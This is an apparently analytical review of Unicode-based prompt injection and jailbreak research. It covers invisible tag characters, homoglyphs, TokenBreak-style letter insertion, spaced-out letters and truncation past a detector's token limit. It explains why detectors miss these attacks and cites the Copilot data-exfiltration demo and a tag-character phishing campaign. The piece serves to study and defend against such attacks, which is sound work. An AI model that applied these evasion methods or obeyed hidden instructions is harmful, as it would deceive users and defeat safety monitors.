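Mathematics is also a demanding test of reading, because one misread number makes the answer wrong. A model could probably miss several words of a request to recommend a lender and still understand it.

Breaking words into single letters causes little of the trouble. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B clean text with each letter as a separate token, its accuracy dropped only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The larger models evidently struggle more with the noise between the letters than with the splitting, and the researchers consider two ways the models might remove that noise.

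One method is explicit rewriting, in which the model writes out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. With thinking switched off and one insertion per character, Qwen3-30B attempted this in 67% of its answers and solved about half of those problems, compared with a third of the rest. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 10.0% to 50.8% with an example, so its result in the table is poor partly because it didn't try this method.

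The other mechanism is implicit denoising, in which the model recovers the meaning while it processes the input, before it writes anything. Three observations support this explanation. The model produces the clean copies in whole words, not letter by letter. Some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, concentrate on the visible characters. Accuracy also falls on long texts, whereas a mechanical rule such as "skip every second character" would work equally well at any length. Zhuo and colleagues favour the implicit explanation but have not established it, and a model could easily use both mechanisms on the same text.

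*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models recognise homoglyphs (look-alike letters) and restore the original characters, but fail to do so for some.

### From reading to obeying

A model can read an instruction and still ignore it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) is a useful comparison because its attacks need no decoding. From the code-sharing site GitHub, it collected 43 real injections hidden in HTML comments, which are ordinary text that a web page doesn't display. The researchers replayed each one to five current models, which acted as the targeted agent with simulated tools.

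Four of the five models never followed an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model named gpt-5.6-luna, followed 8 of the 43 (19%). Each model received each attack only once. Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 runs and Claude Opus in 22, so their zero counts may reflect missing answers more than resistance to the attacks.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) found much higher success rates with altered characters in a test of ten harmful requests on seven open models. Attacks with zero-width characters succeeded 54.2% of the time, and attacks with look-alikes from other alphabets succeeded 58.7%. The average success rate across all attack types ranged from 18.5% for gpt-oss-20b to 85.5% for Mistral 7B.

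These are jailbreaks, and the grading relied partly on keyword rules. A model that answers harmful requests in plain text will also answer altered ones, so the rates are weak evidence of the characters' effect unless they are compared with rates for the same requests unaltered.

### Invisible text that says nothing

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Its attack falls outside both categories of altered text because it left a harmful request in plain words and appended hundreds of variation selectors that neither encode a message nor split any word. A search program adjusted the selectors until the model became more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". The search needs the model's next-token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can see.

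The share of 50 harmful requests that each model answered shows what the search added:

| Model | Request alone | Random selectors | Selectors found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Invisible characters can therefore make a model more likely to follow text it could already read, so compliance can exceed the rate measured on plain text. However, these models are small and old, and the search ran for up to 10,000 steps per request in each of five rounds.

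Gao and colleagues then applied the method to prompt injection. The user asked the model to classify a film review as positive or negative, but a planted instruction told it to check a message for spam instead. All four models did the attacker's task in all 50 samples, compared with 0 to 12% without the invisible suffix. But the search had promoted "Spam" as the first word of the reply, so a model could appear to have done the attacker's task without following the instruction. Random selectors, which promoted no particular word, succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and never on either Llama model.

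The suffix doesn't disguise the request itself. A detector whose software discards variation selectors would receive the attack in plain words.

### Multiplying evasion by compliance

No single study of Unicode tags measures both evasion and compliance. Multiplying the 90.15% average evasion rate from Hackett and colleagues by compliance rates from other experiments gives an illustration:

| Condition for the target model | Compliance | Evasion × compliance |
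|---|---|---|
| Quiz, no hints or tools | at most 1.1% | at most about 1% |
| Quiz, tools but no hints | 0 to 11% | 0 to about 10% |
| Quiz, tools and hints, most susceptible pairs | 98 to 100% | 88 to 90% |
| Homework, Gemini and Grok, no hints | 18 of 18 | about 90% |

These figures are not estimates for any real system, because the detectors, target models and texts differ between the studies, and the calculation assumes that a model obeys the missed attacks as often as the rest. The first two rows also use the highest rates for any model and either encoding. For GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the detectors in the evasion study, compliance with tags was 0.1% even with the hinted runs included, which would put the product near one in a thousand. The result for each homework model, six successes in six trials, is compatible with a true rate as low as about 61%.

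Even 1% can be worthwhile for an attacker, since a thousand emails would produce about ten successes if each had the same independent chance.

The 90% in the third row is the least realistic figure for an email. The quiz put its hints in the system prompt, which an email's sender can't change. The sender would instead have to explain the encoding in visible words, as FireTail did, and both a detector and the recipient can read those. Neither Hackett and colleagues nor Graves measured how often detectors flag such an explanation, so the evasion rate for tags alone can't be assumed to hold for a message that includes one.

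Models can still obey instructions in an encoding that evades detectors well. Tags had a high evasion rate, and Gemini and Grok followed instructions encoded with them almost perfectly in the homework test. In the quiz without hints, however, the encodings that evaded detectors best were the ones models obeyed least. Emoji smuggling also fits that pattern, since it evaded every detector but Gemini could not decode it unaided.

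Perturbations don't clearly work better for the attacker either. The nine techniques other than tags, emoji smuggling and deletion evaded detection about 63% of the time on average. If gpt-5.6-luna processed the altered text as well as plain text and followed 19% of the injections that evaded detection, the attack would succeed about 12% of the time. The same calculation gives zero for the four models that followed none of the GitHub injections.

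Experiments that run the detector and the target model together avoid this guesswork. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite this way, though it hid the instructions in numerical data rather than invisible characters. A group of classifiers cut the success rate of one hiding method from 92.7% to zero. Another method succeeded 94.3% of the time with the classifiers in place, about as often as with no defence. By a stricter standard of success, that method's rate ranged from 28.8% to 81.6%, depending on the attacker's goal.

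An attacker can also search for text that both evades the detector and works on the target model. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) tested this approach on an AI agent that analyses software. The detector labelled the resulting text benign in all 20 test cases, and the attack succeeded in 18 of them.

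## Why do the detector and the target model read the same text differently?

The detector and the target model receive the same code points, but a separate program prepares the text for each model by cleaning it and cutting it into tokens. Each token is then replaced by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the model's learned parameters turn these numbers into a verdict or a reply. The two readings can differ at any of these steps, and the fix depends on which one. For example, if the cleaning program has deleted an instruction, more training won't help the detector find it.

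### Cleaning before tokenization

Model developers choose different rules for cleaning text. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documentation describes the rules for BERT, a family of small encoders. By default, these rules remove control characters and replace every kind of whitespace with an ordinary space. They can also strip accents, which turns "fündïng" into "funding".

Another set of rules comes from Google's translation system. In Hugging Face's example, these rules replace an invisible null character between "Hello" and "World" with a space. Replacing the invisible character in the phishers' altered word with a space would produce "fun ding", whereas deleting it would restore "funding".

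SentencePiece, a tokenization library, offers a choice of normalization rules. According to Debian's copy of its documentation, *normalization.md*, they range from "identity", which changes nothing, to the default, a variant of NFKC. NFKC is a standard Unicode procedure that replaces many variant characters with ordinary ones. It turns the full-width "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ" into "funding" but leaves a Cyrillic "і" alone because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "i".

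Unicode puts the invisible character in the phishers' word in its "Format" category, not its "Control" category, so whether BERT-style cleaning removes it depends on whether the software counts format characters as control characters. If it does, that would explain why invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues tested.

Deleting invisible characters can help or harm the detector. Deletion repairs the altered word "funding", but it also removes any message encoded in invisible characters from the detector's input. The target model may still receive that message if its own software keeps the characters. According to Mindgard, this is how emoji smuggling evaded every detector in the test by Hackett and colleagues.

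### Three ways to cut text into tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The three common methods described in Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* all keep frequent words whole and break rare ones into smaller pieces, so "annoyingly" might become "annoying" and "ly".

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by merging characters. Suppose the training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The letters "u" and "g" appear together 20 times, more than any other adjacent pair, so BPE merges them into "ug". Next it merges "u" and "n" into "un", which occurs 16 times. It keeps merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

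To tokenize new text, BPE starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) traces this for the word "hello" in the tokenizer of Qwen, a family of open language models. The tokenizer first forms "el", then "lo", then "ello", and finally the whole word.

WordPiece, the method of the BERT family, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses pairs by a different score:

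$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{\text{frequency}(ab)}{\text{frequency}(a)\times\text{frequency}(b)}$$

In the example above, "gs" scores 5/(20 × 5) = 0.05 and "ug" scores 20/(36 × 20) = 0.028, so WordPiece merges "gs" first, although "ug" is four times as common. WordPiece tokenizes new text without replaying the merges. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025, *The TokenBreak Attack*).

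Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a large vocabulary and discards the least useful pieces. Each remaining piece has a probability $p$ based on how often it occurs, and the probability of a split into pieces $t_1, \dots, t_k$ is the product:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(t_i)$$

A Unigram tokenizer picks the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. In an example from Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, "unhug" becomes "un" and "hug", with a probability of 16/210 × 15/210, or about 0.0054. Splitting "hug" into "h" and "ug" would lower the product to about 0.0005, so "hug" stays whole even though it isn't at the start of the word.

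When a text contains a character that no piece in the vocabulary covers, many tokenizers insert an unknown token, a single placeholder for everything outside the vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, WordPiece marks the whole word as unknown even when it could match the beginning of the word, while BPE marks only the missing character.

Byte-level BPE avoids unknown tokens because its vocabulary includes all 256 possible byte values, and computers store every character as one or more bytes. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. Unigram tokenizers can also use bytes, through an option called byte fallback, but it is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*.

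### "Funding" in each tokenizer

The following splits of the phishers' word are schematic, because the actual pieces depend on each model's vocabulary. They assume that the clean word is one token and that the invisible character survives the cleaning step but is missing from the vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding |
|---|---|
| WordPiece | one unknown token |
| BPE on characters | "fun", unknown token, "ding" |
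| Byte-level BPE | "fun", one to four byte tokens, "ding" |
| Unigram without byte fallback | "fun", unknown token, "ding" |
| Unigram with byte fallback | "fun", four byte tokens, "ding" |

Of the tokenizers, WordPiece loses the most text. One invisible character turns "business funding" into "business" and a placeholder, so the classifier can only guess the second word from the surrounding words. The other tokenizers keep all the letters but split them into pieces with unrelated meanings.

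Chester checked a sample of well-known open models, including DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, and found that most use BPE. Many detectors use WordPiece or Unigram, so an attacker can often expect the target model to split the text into different tokens than the detector does.

The difference is larger for a hidden encoding, which consists entirely of such characters. Suppose the detector has no byte fallback and no tag characters in its vocabulary. Invisible copies of "A" and "B" then both become the unknown token, so the detector cannot distinguish a hidden instruction from a meaningless string of the same length.

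A byte-level target model receives more information because it reads the bytes of each character. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes, writes each tag character as four bytes. The first two are the same throughout the block, but the last differs between the invisible "A" and the invisible "B". The model can therefore tell the characters apart, and if it has learned the pattern, it can decode the message.

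Deleted characters and unknown tokens can produce the same evasion rate, but they need different fixes. If the detector's software deletes the characters, the detector receives an ordinary email and has nothing to flag. Fifty unknown tokens in a row are at least a sign that something is odd, and training could teach the detector to flag such runs, though it might then also flag harmless text in scripts missing from its vocabulary. Hackett and colleagues don't report which tokens each detector received, so their 90.15% evasion rate for tags may combine both failures.

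### The length limit

Detectors can also miss text that comes too late in the message. Meta's sample code for Prompt Guard discards anything beyond the detector's 512-token limit. Protect AI's sample code for its own detector, in *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, does the same.

Suppose the lender's email is 600 tokens long, with the planted instruction at the end. An application that copies the sample code will classify the first 512 tokens and send all 600 to the target model. The instruction never reaches the detector, even though nobody has altered a character. Splitting the email into segments, as Meta recommends, allows the detector to process all of it.

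Character perturbations increase the number of tokens, so less text fits within a detector's 512-token limit. If every letter became its own token, only 73 seven-letter words would fit. Hackett and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit a detector's limited input size, but they did not test this.

### One extra letter

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), a study by the security company HiddenLayer, provides the most direct evidence that tokenization matters. The attack adds a visible letter to the front of selected words, which changes how the tokenizer splits them, but a reader would take the letter for a typing error.

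For example, someone could write "ofunding" instead of "funding". A WordPiece tokenizer takes the longest piece it can match from the left, which might be "of", and then splits the rest into "und" and "ing", so the token "funding" is lost. A Unigram tokenizer compares different ways to split the whole word and would probably prefer "o" and "funding" to three fragments, so the detector still receives the token it learned about in training.

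These splits are also schematic, but Evans and colleagues show the same pattern in real output. BPE and WordPiece each split an altered word into three fragments, while Unigram kept the original word together.

Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers. For each of three tasks (detecting prompt injections, spam and toxic comments), they chose one classifier with each of three types of tokenizer and ran 1,000 malicious texts through it. The prompt injections came from a game in which players attack a chatbot. A search program then found the words that most affected the classifier's score and tried adding letters to them.

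The program altered only texts that the classifier had caught. The published success rate is therefore the share of original detections lost, the quantity $L$ defined earlier. The last column below follows by arithmetic:

| Task | Tokenizer | Caught before | Detections lost ($L$) | All texts missed after ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 39.1% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 48.2% |
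| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 6.1% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 79.1% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Toxic comments | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 41.4% |
| Toxic comments | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 81.2% |
| Toxic comments | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | 12.3% |

Under the attack, the Unigram classifiers lost no detections, while the WordPiece classifiers lost 56% on average and the BPE classifiers 11%. But the large losses were all on spam and toxic comments. Of the two susceptible prompt-injection detectors, one lost only 13 of 622 detections and the other only 70 of 588.

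Evans and colleagues advise choosing a detector with a Unigram tokenizer. That would have been the worst choice for these prompt injections, because the Unigram detector missed 64.4% of the attacks even before they were altered. The other two detectors still missed fewer attacks after alteration.

Schulz and colleagues argue that BPE and WordPiece are vulnerable because both cut words from left to right. That describes WordPiece well, but in Chester's example of "hello", BPE makes its first merge in the middle of the word. The difference may help explain why the BPE classifiers lost fewer detections, though nobody has tested this.

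A developer can usually tell the tokenizer from the model family. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE, and newer DeBERTa models use Unigram. (HiddenLayer sells a product that identifies model families, so it has an interest in the point.)

Researchers have much less evidence about target models. Schulz and colleagues gave two altered prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. It refused one request and misunderstood the other, much as it had with the original prompts. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their practical tests produced no undesirable output. The altered words were still readable, but HiddenLayer has not shown that an attack using them succeeds.

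### Cutting the text with a different tokenizer

The classifiers in the table differ in more than their tokenizers, so the table alone can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The defence that Schulz and colleagues propose comes closer, because it leaves the detector's learned parameters unchanged. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text. Another program then looks up each piece in the detector's own vocabulary and uses the original tokenizer only for pieces that are missing.

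| Task | BPE: detections lost before, after | WordPiece: detections lost before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09%, 0% | 11.90%, 0.17% |
| Spam | 4.28%, 4.08% | 78.93%, 29.74% |
| Toxic comments | 25.26%, 18.88% | 76.05%, 22.93% |

The defence cut the average loss across the six classifiers from 33.09% to 12.63%. The WordPiece classifiers lost 1,450 detections without it and 476 with it, a drop of two thirds. For the BPE classifiers, the number fell only from 253 to 188.

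This shows that the cuts caused much of the failure, at least for WordPiece. Something else also contributed, because many texts still evaded detection after a Unigram tokenizer had cut them. One possible reason is that the other classifiers were trained on text cut differently, so the Unigram pieces matched their training data less well.

The defence needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Schulz and colleagues don't report false positive rates or how well the detectors perform on unaltered attacks when the tokens come from another tokenizer. It is also unclear whether they reran the search program against the defended detectors. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for alterations that also work against Unigram.

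### Unigram detectors can fail too

Chester found such alterations for Prompt Guard 2, which has a Unigram tokenizer. Its cleaning step removes the spaces between words, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". Without spaces to mark where words begin, the tokenizer can split the text in the wrong places. In one of Chester's examples, it split "and refuse" into "andre" and "fuse", and "in any" into "ina" and "ny".

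Unigram tokenizers choose the most probable split of a text. This protected words in the HiddenLayer study, but it can also merge a word with its neighbour. Chester used this effect to write an instruction whose most suspicious words no longer appeared among the detector's tokens. The detector gave it an 82% chance of being benign. Qwen 2.5's BPE tokenizer kept the words apart, and the model's reasoning output included a statement that it should follow the instruction.

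This evidence consists of a handful of examples, with no measured success rate. Chester says he can't offer a formula for texts that target models always understand, and Schulz and colleagues object that this method often produces text the model can't fully understand. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a Unigram tokenizer doesn't make a detector immune.

Hackett and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale. Meta's first Prompt Guard and both Protect AI detectors are based on newer DeBERTa models, a family that Evans and colleagues list as using Unigram tokenization. Yet Prompt Guard detected about 70% fewer prompt injections when the characters changed.

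The first version of Protect AI's detector also did badly on jailbreaks. It caught 98.71% of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks but missed an average of 51.39% after alteration. The two hidden encodings can account for only part of this. Even if they evaded the detector every time, the other ten techniques must have evaded it about 42% of the time on average.

HiddenLayer's result therefore applies only to an extra letter at the front of a word. If a homoglyph appears in the middle of a word, Unigram cannot recover the whole word unless the cleaning step replaces the homoglyph first.

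### Two detectors with the same base model

Protect AI fine-tuned both versions of its detector from the same base model, deberta-v3-base, and they are the same size. They probably also share a tokenizer, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer so that the embeddings still match the tokens. If tokenization and size determined how well a detector works, the two versions should perform about equally.

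On Protect AI's own test of 20,000 prompts, the first version of its detector was 94.8% accurate and the second 95.25%, and both caught more than 99% of the attacks. The first version did far worse on the prompt injections that Hackett and colleagues used, both before and after the injections were altered.

Their baseline miss rates already differ by about 46 percentage points, and the altered characters add only about 11. So the comparison is strong evidence that training affects detection in general, but weaker evidence about how it affects the detection of altered characters.

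According to *NEW to LLM Guard*, its announcement of the second version, Protect AI assembled more than 300,000 prompts, generated synthetic examples to address the first version's failures, and removed most jailbreaks from the training data. The model card adds that the company tried more than 20 configurations. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. Neither document says how much text with altered characters the training data contained, so the improvement on such text could be deliberate or a side effect.

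### The letters that fine-tuning barely changed

A study of Prompt Guard looked for the effect of training inside the detector. Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024), by a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, compared the detector with mDeBERTa, the general-purpose encoder from which Meta had fine-tuned it. For every token that the models share, the researchers calculated how far fine-tuning had moved its embedding. If $e_i(t)$ is the $i$-th of the $d$ numbers that represent token $t$ in the base model, and $e_i'(t)$ the same number in Prompt Guard, the mean absolute error is

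$$\text{MAE}(t)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|e_i'(t)-e_i(t)\right|$$

The average over all shared tokens was below 0.0003. Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" moved the most. "Poem" probably stands out because of a known attack that asks a model to repeat the word forever. Single English letters, emoji and other symbols hardly moved.

Robust Intelligence tested whether Prompt Guard would recognise an attack whose letters were spaced apart, like "f u n d i n g". The test used 450 harmful prompts, all of which Prompt Guard had caught in their ordinary form. After the researchers spaced out the letters and removed the punctuation, it caught only one. A Unigram tokenizer gives little protection against this change, because the spaces prevent the letters from forming the original word.

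SC Media, a security news site, reports that Prompt Guard had classed 433 of the prompts as injections and 17 as jailbreaks. One of its examples is a plain question about making a weapon, which Prompt Guard labelled an injection although it doesn't try to redirect an application. Robust Intelligence gives no results for harmless prompts, with or without added spaces, so its test can't show how much of the perfect starting score came from over-flagging.

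The failure is beyond doubt, since 449 of 450 detections disappeared, but the explanation is less certain. Fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the embeddings, so a letter whose embedding stays the same can still contribute to a different verdict. A letter's embedding might also stay the same because letters occur about equally often in attacks and harmless text. Robust Intelligence made a successful prediction from the embeddings, but it didn't retrain the detector on spaced-out text to see whether the failure would disappear.

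Larger language models handle separated letters much better. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude understood a spaced-out instruction, though both refused to follow it. In the test by Zhuo and colleagues, splitting clean text into single letters barely lowered a Qwen model's accuracy. Separated letters therefore still carry enough information to recover the text, but Prompt Guard evidently didn't use it.

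### How much is due to size and how much to training?

Chester suggests model size as one explanation. He thinks a detector as small as Prompt Guard 2 is unlikely to work out the meaning of broken words, whereas OpenAI's o3, which he believes has hundreds of billions of parameters, can do so easily. This is plausible, but he did not compare models that had the same training but different sizes.

Model size can't fully explain the difference. Protect AI's two detectors are the same size, and the small encoders that Mashaido and Das trained on obfuscated prompts classified them almost perfectly. The target model in the HiddenLayer study, Qwen3-0.6B, was also small, with about 600 million parameters, roughly twice as many as Prompt Guard has when its vocabulary table is included. It still handled the two altered prompts much like the originals.

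A detector also learns from a much narrower collection of text than a target model, which learns to continue all sorts of text, including text with typing errors and odd formatting. The results with one added letter suggest that a detector may come to rely on a few telltale words, because those are enough to separate the examples in its training data.

Meta says it trained Prompt Guard on web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, synthetic injections and the results of attacks on earlier versions. The detector caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data, 97.5% from an unfamiliar collection, and 71.4% of a set of difficult indirect injections. Meta's five test sets cover new attacks and other languages, but its documentation doesn't mention one with altered characters. Meta does warn that people could use the openly available model to construct text that misleads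 it.

Hackett and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on more diverse data resist altered characters better, and that guardrails fail partly because their training data differs from the target model's. They trained no detectors themselves, so their experiment can't confirm either idea. A proper test would be to fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same examples, varying only the share with altered characters. Protect AI's two versions are the closest example here, but the company changed both the amount and the content of the training data.

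## What has been observed in deployed products and real attacks?

Researchers have used invisible characters in an attack on a commercial AI assistant, and criminals have put them into millions of phishing emails. At least one scam website has combined them with instructions to an AI system. None of these is a confirmed case of an attacker using altered characters to get a prompt injection past a deployed detector and into a model that followed it.

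### A demonstration against Microsoft Copilot

*Reverse CAPTCHA* credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with showing that Unicode tags could carry invisible prompts into Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and help get private data out through links. *ASCII smuggling attack exposes Microsoft AI Copilot data* (2024), a post on the law blog Internet, IT & e-Discovery, describes what appears to be the same attack. The attacker shares a malicious document in a chat, and its prompt injection makes Copilot search for sensitive data, such as one-time login codes. Copilot then puts that data in a link, written in invisible characters. If the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server.

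In the blog's account, the invisible characters hide stolen data from the user as it is sent out. This is a different task from getting an instruction past a detector, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*, the researchers recommended that Copilot stop interpreting or displaying tags. They also objected to clickable links, which can leak data, and to Copilot calling tools automatically. TechRadar reports that Microsoft has since addressed the issue, but Microsoft could have stopped the attack by changing any one of these behaviors, so the fix isn't evidence that Copilot now removes tags.

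### A search for smuggled instructions

Microsoft researchers found the phishing emails with the altered word "funding" by accident while working on prompt-injection protection for Defender for Office 365, the company's email security service. They had written a rule that flags any message containing a character from the Tags block, hoping to find emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

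At first the rule kept flagging harmless messages, all of which contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and people who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. Then, in February 2026, the numbers jumped:

| Date | Messages that matched the rule |
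|---|---|
| 8 February | about 21,000 |
| 9 February | more than 1.3 million |
| 26 February, the peak | about 2.37 million |
| Weekdays in late March | roughly 80% fewer than in the first phase |
| After 15 May | a sharp drop, then occasional small spikes |

(From the peak onwards, the figures count only the campaign's own sender domains.)

Volumes rose about sixtyfold from Sunday 8 February to Monday 9 February. They had also been low throughout the week before, so the fact that these senders sent almost nothing at weekends can't explain the jump. Microsoft gives two different values for the earlier level. The one in a chart caption, in the low thousands, would make the increase even larger.

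When the researchers read a sample of the flagged emails, they found no instructions to an AI assistant. The emails advertised business loans and credit lines, and the tag characters only split up words such as "funding". Microsoft attributes roughly 96% of the flagged volume to this campaign. The rest came from unrelated senders, mainly gateways and personal mailbox providers. Since the researchers read only a sample, a few emails with smuggled instructions could be among the millions flagged.

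The senders spread their mail over 148 finance-themed domains on 9 February alone. The busiest sent 30,442 flagged messages, about 2% of that day's total, so blocking any single domain would have stopped little of the mail. The senders also used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the volume came from one block of 256 network addresses. That block also carries ordinary newsletters, so a filter that blocked it would have stopped legitimate mail too.

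Phishers used zero-width characters against Microsoft's filters as early as 2018. The scale of the 2026 attacks was new, and so was their use of tag characters, which AI security research had made famous. Fortra, another security company, had documented the same loan-themed campaign before the senders adopted tag characters, and the campaign continued after they had mostly stopped using them.

### Did the invisible characters help the phishers?

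Microsoft's report shows that attackers used tag characters against text filters in bulk emails for about three months. It isn't evidence of successful prompt injection, because the emails contained no instructions for a model to follow.

The report is also weak evidence that the method works against filters. Microsoft says that Defender flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that didn't depend on noticing the tag characters, including sender and link reputation, authentication checks, and machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. We can't tell from the combined figure whether a text classifier missed all of these emails or caught most of them by itself.

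Microsoft has not published a comparison of how its classifier scores the same emails with and without the characters, which would show their effect. Hackett and colleagues made that comparison for prompt injections. Microsoft argues that misleading machine-learning classifiers was a "bigger prize" for the senders than evading keyword filters. That is plausible given how tokenizers split altered words, but it is an inference about the senders' motives.

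If the 99% rate held every day, the other layers left fewer than about 24,000 messages unflagged on the busiest day. The rule for tag characters may have caught some of those. A flagged message may still have reached an inbox. Microsoft sells Defender, so it has an interest in the result.

The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the campaign failed, but the data are too limited to show that. They cover only the mail that Microsoft's service processed. Other email providers may have done better or worse, and nobody has reported how many recipients responded. The senders kept using the characters for three months, which suggests that they saw some benefit, but then continued sending mail without them.

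ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique and found that its checks give messages the same verdict with or without invisible characters. It said it also treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious. If the verdicts already matched in February, the plain versions of these emails would have got through ActiveCampaign's checks too. The statement doesn't include the test date, so the result may reflect improvements made after February.

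Defender has one defence that doesn't depend on code points. It can take a picture of a message and use optical character recognition to extract the text a person would see. This restores the altered word "funding" but loses any hidden encoding, so Defender would still need to examine the stored characters to find one.

### Hidden instructions on the web

Email is hard for outsiders to study, but anyone can download large parts of the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions. They took the pages from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines.

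The researchers first collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and varied the wording until they had 3,963. Software then searched every page for these phrases and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, such as those in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected examples by hand, and confirmed 15,387 as instructions aimed at an AI system.

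The Common Crawl part contained 12,075 of these on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Just 54 templates account for 95% of cases, so there were fewer independent authors than cases.

Many of the authors were also not attackers in the usual sense. About 4,100 of the instructions try to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 try to expose automated visitors. The largest group, nearly 8,900, tries to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Only 13 try to extract secrets or a system's instructions. (Some instructions belong to more than one group.)

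To find out whether people could see the instructions, the researchers opened the pages in an automated browser in January 2026:

| Location of the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that browsers don't display, such as HTTP headers and comments | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| Page elements, concealed by styling or layout | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| Page elements, visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Page elements, since removed or on unreachable pages | 1,669 | 10.8% |

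About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. Readers couldn't see 88% of the instructions, a figure that Khodayari and colleagues round down to 87%. The share is 98% when instructions that had disappeared or that the browser couldn't reach are excluded.

### How many used invisible characters?

The researchers didn't count invisible characters, so the study gives no figure for them. Its ten categories of concealment all concern how a browser draws the page. They include text in the background colour, tiny letters, text outside the visible area and text covered by other elements. An instruction hidden in one of these ways could also contain invisible characters.

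Khodayari and colleagues' search would also have missed many instructions containing invisible characters, because it looked for the 3,963 phrases in their ordinary spelling. They acknowledge that they may have missed obfuscated instructions and call their total a lower bound. The share of instructions with invisible characters is therefore unknown.

Other surveys have the same limitation because they also searched for readable phrases. Google searched Common Crawl for well-known phrases, then had its Gemini model classify the matches and people review the results. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, with little sophistication. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security company Forcepoint, reports ten injections on live websites. A search for readable phrases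 is bound to find mostly unsophisticated attacks, so these results can't show that sophisticated ones are rare.

Microsoft's email rule has the opposite limitation. It catches tag characters whatever their purpose, but misses zero-width characters, homoglyphs and plain-text instructions. A better survey would run the phrase search twice on the same pages, first on the raw text and then after decoding tag characters and removing other invisible characters. The additional matches would give a first estimate of the share that the raw-text search misses, though homoglyphs would need a separate step.

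Page styling and invisible characters also pose different problems for a detector. White text on a white background is invisible to a reader, but software that extracts the page's text gets an ordinary sentence, as does the detector. Most of the hidden instructions in the study are of this kind, so a detector can easily read them if it receives the part of the page that contains them. The 88% figure measures what people can't see, so it isn't an evasion rate.

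Extracting the text has a cost, however. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, without a detector in front. They gave each model the pages in four formats:

| Format of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
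| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

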